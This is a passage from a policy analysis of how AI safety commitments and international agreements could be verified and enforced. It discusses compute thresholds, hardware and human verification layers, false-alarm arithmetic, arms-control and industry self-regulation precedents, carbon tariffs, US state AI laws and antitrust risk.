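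None of these assessments records a company having to decide whether to release a model that it had found to exceed its own threshold for intolerable risk. There is therefore no meaningful way yet to measure how often companies keep the Seoul promise to withhold such models.

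## Which commitments can outsiders check?

Kinds of commitment differ greatly in verifiability, which is how reliably and at what cost others can find out whether a party complies. Audits of companies' promises have depended heavily on what the companies chose to publish.

### From published documents to safe behaviour

The table ranks five common kinds of commitment, starting with the easiest to check.

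| Commitment | What outsiders observe | Who can check | How a party could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Whether it exists and what it contains | Anyone | Publish a policy that asks for little |
| Admit an auditor | Whether the auditor got in, and what the auditor reports | The auditor directly, everyone else through the report | Give the auditor a narrow remit |
| Limit computing power | How many chips a party has, where they are and how much work they do | Inspectors and other governments | Stay under a limit that no longer tracks the danger |
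| Run a specified test | Which model the party tested, how, and with what result | An evaluator with access to the model | Run a test that is out of date |
| Keep a model's behaviour safe | A sample of what the model does | Nobody completely | Point to good results on the sample |

An auditor knows whether a company let it in, but what it learns depends on how much it is allowed to see. Amodei wants evaluators inside companies to have the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The White House Accord requires only an outside auditor, so a company could comply by using an auditor who reads only the documents that managers select.

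Evaluators with employee-level access could also check promises that outsiders can't today. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

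Test results are harder to check than they seem. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of asking novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. An evaluator can confirm both groups' success rates, but must also confirm that the tested model is the one the company uses. Even then, the result may be too imprecise to settle whether the company complied. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a standard had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

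A promise that a model will behave safely covers everything the model does for every user, but testers see only a sample. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time, yet with a million conversations a day, the model would do it about 100 times a day. The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

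The commitments that are easiest for outsiders to check therefore reveal the least about danger. Limits on computing power fall in the middle of the ranking, which helps explain why so many proposed treaties rely on them.

### Why treaty drafters like to count chips

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposals for international agreements regulate models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, with suggested thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. They quote an earlier paper that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and anyone with access can count them.

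Outsiders can monitor chips more easily than electricity, algorithms or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has too many other uses to reveal much about AI, and that algorithms and data take up hardly any physical space. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model now costs. An inspectorate would therefore have few places to watch.

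To estimate roughly what different thresholds mean in practice, suppose a leading chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and a training run lasts 90 days.

| Training compute | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 |
| 10^24 operations | 320 |
| 10^22 operations | 3 |

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. A limit of 10^25 is near the bottom of that range, and one of 10^24 is well below it.

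### Why the count reveals less than it used to

Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls a gain in software efficiency. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that at Anthropic, algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

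Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A law that covered only models above 10^26 would therefore miss some of the most capable ones. The same article reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew this conclusion himself and said the company had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, called the news very bad for treaties based on compute, and a reply noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26.

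Lowering the threshold helps for a while. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about two years of progress. But inspectors must then look for groups of 3,200 chips instead of 32,000, and for groups of 320 after another tenfold cut.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that accepts this burden. The draft bans training above 10^24 operations and allows at most 16 leading chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in one place without monitoring. At the rate assumed in the table, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would otherwise weaken the cap on computing power every year. Most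 of the evidence on research would have to come from interviews and whistleblowers, because inspectors can't count research as they can count chips.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss. It records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. He proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), and the capability scores use Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

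| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, because reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can greatly improve a model without changing that loss. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers' figures are also hard to compare, because companies train on different data and divide text into different units. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models and outside auditors based at the company.

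Computing power still works as a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely, but it can't serve as a permanent limit on what anyone may build. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier every year as chips and algorithms improve, so they see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do.

### Six layers of verification

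Two surveys set out how governments might check an agreement on AI. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions:

1. Did developers train and run their models in the way they declared?
2. Do those models meet the rules?
3. Did anyone use a known data centre for undeclared work?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

An agreement is only as verifiable as the weakest of the four answers. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 40 percent of the time, a party that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre, so the real detection rate would be about 40 percent.

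Baker and colleagues then describe six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | What it would detect | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Differences between the models, code and data a chip ran and those its owner declared | Limited versions exist, but they are not secure enough to rely on against a hostile state |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, but need development and testing |
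| Sensors for power use and similar signals | More work than the owner declared | Could fit existing data centres, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other or the declarations | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden facilities and concealed work | States already have agencies for this, but third parties can't easily check their findings |

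The three layers based on people are the most readily available because they need little new technology. The three based on hardware could eventually allow much more precise checks. Chip security features offer the fullest view of what a chip has done, but chips with flawed features may need replacing. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

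Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give rough timetables for when verification methods could be ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Engineers could probably design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods need years of research.

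Political will can make up for some of the missing technology. A government that admits inspectors to its data centres doesn't have to wait for devices that can verify remotely what its chips are doing. But Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders strongly want an agreement, and the unfinished technology is most needed for governments that are least willing to accept inspectors.

### What happens when the alarm is wrong

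Any of these methods will sometimes point to a violation that didn't happen. Suppose the chance of this is 3 percent a year for each honest party. With n honest parties, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is

1 − 0.97^n

which comes to 17 percent with six parties and 46 percent with 20. If one detected breach ended cooperation for good, as in the repeated game, a standard that everybody kept would collapse by mistake after about six years on average with six parties, and after little more than two years with 20. The number of parties, which mattered little when detection was perfect, matters a good deal when it isn't.

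Most alarms may also be false, even when the monitoring system is fairly accurate. If 50 parties each have a 2 percent chance of cheating in any year, then over 20 years there would be about 20 cases of cheating and 980 of honest conduct. A system that catches 80 percent of the cheating and wrongly flags 3 percent of the honest conduct would raise about 16 correct alarms and 29 false ones.

A second, independent check with the same error rates would greatly reduce false alarms. If both checks had to raise an alarm before anyone made an accusation, they would catch about 13 of the 20 cheats and produce only one false alarm. However, seven cheats would escape, compared with four under a single check. The checks also have to be independent, since a fault in a data centre's records could cause errors in both.

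More verification layers make false accusations more likely if any single alarm counts as proof. If each of six layers had a 3 percent chance a year of a false alarm per party, six honest parties would face a 67 percent chance of at least one false accusation a year.

For these reasons, the response to an alarm should start small. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, and only later call for a temporary pause or partial penalties. Each step gives an honest party a chance to clear itself, but lengthens the detection lag by giving a dishonest party more time.

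### When an inspection reveals too much

Inspectors who could see everything would make fewer mistakes, but they would also learn things unrelated to compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

In their model, one state could build a new weapon in secret and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. An agreement requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned, for example by attacking. The more monitoring exposes other secrets, the harder it is to meet both requirements.

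The first requirement, in slightly simplified notation, is

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

where τ is the chance of catching a secret effort in any one round and λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that round. S is what the two states together gain from the agreement compared with its collapse, G is what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished, k is the cost of the effort, and d is the discount factor. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

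For illustration, let d be 0.9, S be 2, G be 5 and k be 0.1. If a secret effort has a 20 percent chance of success in each round, monitoring must catch it at least 31 percent of the time. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the minimum rises to 56 percent. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough monitoring for a 50 percent chance of detection, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. Faster technology can therefore rule out an agreement even if inspections work as well as before.

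In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, because the inspected state could open up enough to ensure that cheating would fail, however tempting it was. Distrust alone therefore doesn't explain why agreements are rare.

A party that refuses inspections may be hiding something other than a violation. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments could not be reassured without them, and the dispute contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but not armies or air forces.

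AI companies face the same conflict. METR spent August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Under the terms described in METR's report (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

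McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the details were not published because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one even for somebody who cares only about safety. But readers now have to rely on METR's judgement. That may be acceptable when a respected non-profit reviews one company. China and the United States would find it much harder to agree on a reviewer that both trusted with their secrets.

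Technology might ease the conflict. Some chips already support "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. A verifier could then learn that a model had passed a test without seeing the model. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues warn that current chips are probably not secure enough for use between rival states.

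### Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological ones

Two treaties ban similar weapons but have very different verification systems. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. They must declare their weapons and relevant factories, and a permanent organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check. By July 2023, the organisation had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

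The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

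Coe and Vaynman's argument explains much of the difference. Armies need chemical weapons by the tonne, and the plants that make them are large. Biological weapons are needed in far smaller quantities, and the equipment for making them also makes vaccines, so inspectors would have to look much more closely to be equally confident of compliance. Closer inspection could also expose the laboratories' valuable secrets, such as unpatented drugs and research on defences against disease. The American objections covered both problems.

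The chemical treaty also makes allowances for secrecy. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but the host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. American law also lets the president refuse such an inspection on grounds of national security. No member requested a short-notice inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors relied mostly on routine visits to declared sites, which could miss undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, yet the treaty organisation's investigators later found that Syrian forces had carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018.

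Secrets are only part of the explanation. The United States had already decided in 1991 to give up its chemical weapons, so it had less to lose from inspections, and the chemical industry helped design them. The biological protocol came up for decision in 2001 under a new administration sceptical of multilateral treaties, and much of the American drug industry opposed it. Two treaties are too few to show how much each of these causes mattered.

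An agreement on AI could resemble either the chemical or the biological weapons treaty, depending on what it limits. Large data centres, like chemical plants, are big, few and mostly in civilian hands, and an inspector can count chips without reading anyone's code. Algorithms and trained models are more like biological materials, because they are small, easy to copy and useful for harmless purposes. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, verification will become more like that for biological weapons, where governments have so far failed to agree on inspections.

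### Does verification create political will?

Scher and Thiergart hope that good verification methods could catalyze agreements, as they say has happened before. Weisiger (2024), however, argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that we should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. An older article published by Harvard's Belfer Center concluded from 25 years of arms control that domestic politics regularly defeated otherwise possible agreements.

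Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult largely because inspections can reveal secrets. Sceptics in each country demand strict inspections, which the other country refuses. If a less revealing method could satisfy the sceptics, their opposition would weaken.

Cold War arms control offers evidence both that verification can make agreement possible and that political change can lead governments to accept verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit strategic missiles in 1972, once each could count the other's launchers by satellite. An earlier proposal for a freeze had failed. Better verification made the agreement possible, but both governments already had some interest in one. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on inspections that Soviet leaders had long resisted but accepted after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. The 1963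 test ban avoided the verification problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

Even with better detection, governments can fail to act on violations. The American think tank NIPP, a critic of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violations it has found because it wants to protect the agreement (NIPP 2026).

 A violation that everyone can see still needs somebody willing to respond to it.

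The political will for an AI agreement is missing at present, as Scher and colleagues say of their own draft treaty. Verification research can't create that will, but it can remove one reason for refusing to negotiate. The research also takes much longer than political will can take to change. A serious accident could persuade governments to seek an agreement within weeks. If they had not already funded the research, they could send inspectors to count chips immediately, but most verification methods that protect secrets would still be years from use.

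## Do penalties, laws and markets keep parties to a standard?

In the six-developer model, a developer that breaks the standard gains 3 in that round, and without fines, only the prospect of losing the others' cooperation deters it. If every breach brings an immediate fine of more than 3, the developer does better to keep the standard, whatever the others do and however little it cares about the future. The fine has to exceed 6 if the authorities catch only half of all breaches, and 30 if they catch one in ten. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for impatience and, up to a point, for weak verification.

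Penalties make it harder to judge the effect of other factors, because a standard may hold because somebody punishes those who break it, while observers credit the small number of parties or the quality of the inspections. Comparing two American industry bodies helps separate these explanations. Both were formed in response to disasters, but one had serious penalties behind it and the other had almost none.

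### A velvet glove for the chemical industry

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Public approval of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes list more than 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, a company must keep reducing its waste, but it decides by how much and could comply by using less office paper.

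Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

King and Lenox used the reports that American factories must file on their toxic releases, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, so that they could compare how quickly members and non-members improved.

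Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme, and members improved no faster than other firms. In some comparisons members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. The evidence that the programme failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison group the programme could have looked like a success.

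The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be about 15 percent of the same baseline. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution influenced whether firms joined but had no separate effect on accidents. If that pressure also made managers more careful in general, the estimate is too high.

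The two findings are compatible. An explosion destroys a company's own plant, while much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. A programme without penalties may work where members mainly need advice on protecting themselves, but fail where they have to pay to protect others.

From 2005, the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

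Outside audits may not be enough. Responsible Care's codes may have required too little, since an auditor can confirm that a company has a waste programme even if its emissions haven't fallen. The law also already required much of what auditors checked by the time audits began. According to Quality Digest, 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002.

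### Why nuclear operators listen to INPO

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies after the 2010 spill, gives the fullest account of how it works.

At that time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 people, a third of them permanent inspectors and the rest on loan from the industry, though nobody on loan for a single inspection could come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing its findings. INPO now also monitors plants continuously between visits, according to the American Nuclear Society's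 *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), which shortens the time it takes to detect problems.

INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but once a year its president reads them out privately to the utilities' chief executives. The head of a utility with a plant graded 4 has to explain the result on the spot. A plant graded 5 must shut down, and INPO last gave that grade in the late 1980s.

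Poor grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurer looks at the grades and charges well-run plants lower premiums. No utility has ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and might lose its insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs both with its power to close a plant. When INPO finds serious problems, it tells the NRC. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety failures at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. They sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy them. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

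Peach Bottom is better evidence for the value of penalties than simply comparing INPO with Responsible Care. INPO had far fewer members (26 utilities at the time of the commission's report, against 130 to 160 chemical firms in King and Lenox's data). Its inspectors visited fixed sites with a few reactor designs, and regulation limited competition between utilities, so they had less to lose by sharing information. Any of these differences might explain why INPO did better. At Peach Bottom, however, the inspectors had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, and it took the penalty to get it fixed.

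INPO's overall effect is harder to establish. Emergency shutdowns and radiation exposure fell substantially after the 1980s, but every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout.

Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers. Another hopes to join, but an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, partly because it trusts the industry's own safety culture. If INPO's influence depends on the NRC, and the NRC cuts back because of INPO, both could weaken. AI has many similar newcomers, and they have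 even less reason to feel responsible for their industry's reputation.

### Charging countries for staying out

No world government exists to punish a state that declines to join a treaty, as a regulator can punish a company. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that member states penalize non-members themselves. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

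In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton and all the other high-income countries have joined the club. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside than outside, where it could free-ride. With a 4 percent tariff, joining makes it $44.1 billion better off. Much of that gain comes from the tariff on countries still outside, and that part shrinks as they join.

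Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates from zero to 10 percent.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | What it takes to get regions to join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A tariff of about 2% brings in all of them |
| $25 | 18% | A tariff of about 2% brings in all of them |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
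| $100 | 72% | Even a 10% tariff does not bring in all of them |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. The regions, the pace of change and the ease of checking compliance are held constant, so in this model the tariff alone raises participation from no regions to all of them. But a given tariff does the same harm to a region that stays out whether the carbon price is $25 or $100, while the cost of joining rises steeply with the price. A penalty that is large enough to support an undemanding agreement may therefore be too small to support a demanding one.

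The result also assumes that trade law permits the tariff and forbids non-members to retaliate. Nordhaus warns that such a club could endanger the world trading system. A penalty's effect also depends on its form. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, found that adding even the best-designed carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would deliver only 3.4 percent of what global carbon pricing could. A tax on the carbon in imported goods leaves most of a country's trade untaxed, whereas Nordhaus's tariff applies to all of it.

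No climate club of this kind exists yet, but many environmental treaties restrict trade. In *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*, Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) examined 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. Their coefficients imply that each additional trade restriction goes with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more countries joining later. Provisions that made trade easier had no clear link with either outcome, nor did compliance and enforcement mechanisms.

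In one of their cases, the members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in certain non-member countries. The shipowners wanted to sell in those markets, so they pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras and Panama were among those that joined. Trade restrictions can also create businesses that profit from stricter rules, such as the makers of substitute chemicals under the Montreal Protocol.

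These are associations across treaties, and negotiators may restrict trade mainly in treaties that were going to grow anyway. When Morin and colleagues controlled for how many countries had founded each treaty, the link with later membership shrank by more than half but did not disappear. They found a link with amendments only in treaties that had a procedure for adopting them. Amendments and new members are evidence that countries revise and join a treaty, but not that they comply with it.

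### What would the tariff be for AI?

Governments could put pressure on AI developers through public procurement, access to their markets or the supply of chips. How well each would work depends on what compliance costs. Suppose a thirteen-week test before release costs a developer a fifth of its sales during those weeks, or 5 percent of its annual sales. A government that accounts for 3 percent of the developer's sales can't outweigh that loss by cancelling its contracts. A group of countries that accounts for 25 percent could outweigh it by closing their markets for three months, which would cost the developer a little over 6 percent of its annual sales.

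Procurement is the easiest way to start enforcing a standard, because a government can write safety conditions into its own contracts without other countries' agreement. These conditions could be enough to make a company publish test results or admit an auditor. They would have much less effect on a developer that sells mainly to consumers, and none on one that gives its model away.

Closing a market is a more powerful penalty, but it also hurts the people who use the product. A government whose businesses rely on a model would hesitate to ban it, and the developer would know that. Nordhaus's tariff is more credible because it raises money for the countries that impose it. For the same reason, a large fine is often a better threat than a ban, unless the model is so dangerous that nobody should be using it.

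Chips affect what a developer can build, so withholding them would hurt the most ambitious developers most. But a developer keeps the chips it already has, and better algorithms let it do more with them. Access to new chips also has to depend on compliance with the standard. A government that expects a rival to deny it chips either way does not gain access by complying, so export controls meant to hold back a competitor can't easily also serve as a reward for safety.

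### Turning pledges into duties

American states have begun to make parts of the voluntary commitments compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) sets out the laws in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the first state law to require independent audits. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none had become law.

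| Law or proposal | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Submit to an independent audit every year | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
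| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Not enacted |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Accept government evaluators inside the company, and liability when a model's unintended actions harm third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; most measures would take 18 months to start |

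California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, which would be $600 million for the same company.

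Small fines may be enough to enforce what the states currently require. Publishing a document and reporting an accident cost little, and a company that a court finds in breach also suffers bad publicity. But the thirteen-week test, at 5 percent of annual sales, would cost the same company $1 billion, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision to comply. As in Nordhaus's model, penalties have to increase as the standard gets stricter.

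SB 53 also lets each company largely decide what its framework says, but requires the company to follow what it publishes. That makes it riskier to break a promise but gives lawyers a reason to word promises more vaguely. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may learn of a weaker promise only after the change. The law also requires companies to publish a report on each new frontier model, but only if training used more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

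The federal proposals would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A rich company can't treat a blocked release as a cost of doing business, the way it can a fine. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which no state law does. But if most of its measures took 18 months to take effect, Congress would have to pass it by mid-2027 for them to apply before 2029.

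### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Companies that agree on safety rules before Congress acts risk breaking competition law, which forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell. An agreement not to release any model before thirteen weeks of testing can look like such a restriction, because customers wait longer for better products and no company loses business to a faster rival. Penalties add to the risk, because competitors that jointly expel or boycott a rule-breaker may be suppressing a rival. King and Lenox give competition law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

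On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The plaintiffs will need to prove that an agreement existed, and executives' public support for the same policy is weak evidence of one. But the suit may still make company lawyers wary of letting rivals discuss safety in private, where they could settle the details of a common standard.

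The companies disagree about how much this matters. Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could hold safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right about different kinds of work. Companies already share testing methods through the Frontier Model Forum, which does not require them to hold back products as an agreement to delay releases would. But an agreement to delay releases is also the kind that would make the most difference.

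In November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Under an exemption, companies could use safety talks to fix prices or shut out smaller competitors. Guidance is safer but protects companies less. Companies can learn from it what regulators are likely to prosecute, but it can't stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September. A narrow exemption written into law could prevent such lawsuits.

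AI companies could avoid much of the problem by dividing responsibility as the nuclear industry did at Peach Bottom, where inspectors from INPO, the industry's own body, found the faults and the NRC ordered the shutdown. The companies could agree on how to test models and pay for a body to do it, while a government agency decided whether a model that failed could go on sale. The companies would then not have to agree among themselves to withhold anything. But the arrangement needs an agency with the power to block a release, which the United States does not yet have.

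## Do narrower mandates do better?

Many proposals for international AI standards rest on the hope that a body with a narrower task, like the nuclear industry's inspectors, is more likely to complete it. A body's mandate is narrow if it has few members, covers few subjects or can impose only light obligations. These restrictions have different drawbacks, and a body can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, for example, covered one kind of weapon but included 128 states.

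### Fewer members, fewer subjects or lighter duties

The argument for having few members is that countries that already trust one another can cooperate more deeply. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation on AI among like-minded allies, and narrower common ground when more countries take part. The American broadcaster VOA reported that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

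The countries left out carry on as before, and they may distrust whatever the group produces. China is not one of the ten signatories. When asked about the declaration, a spokesperson for its foreign ministry said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Larger groups can also have strict rules. Gilligan showed that adding members need not loosen an agreement if each can have its own terms.

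A narrower mandate lets negotiators leave out the dispute most likely to make the talks fail. When the United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China in September 2026, it kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

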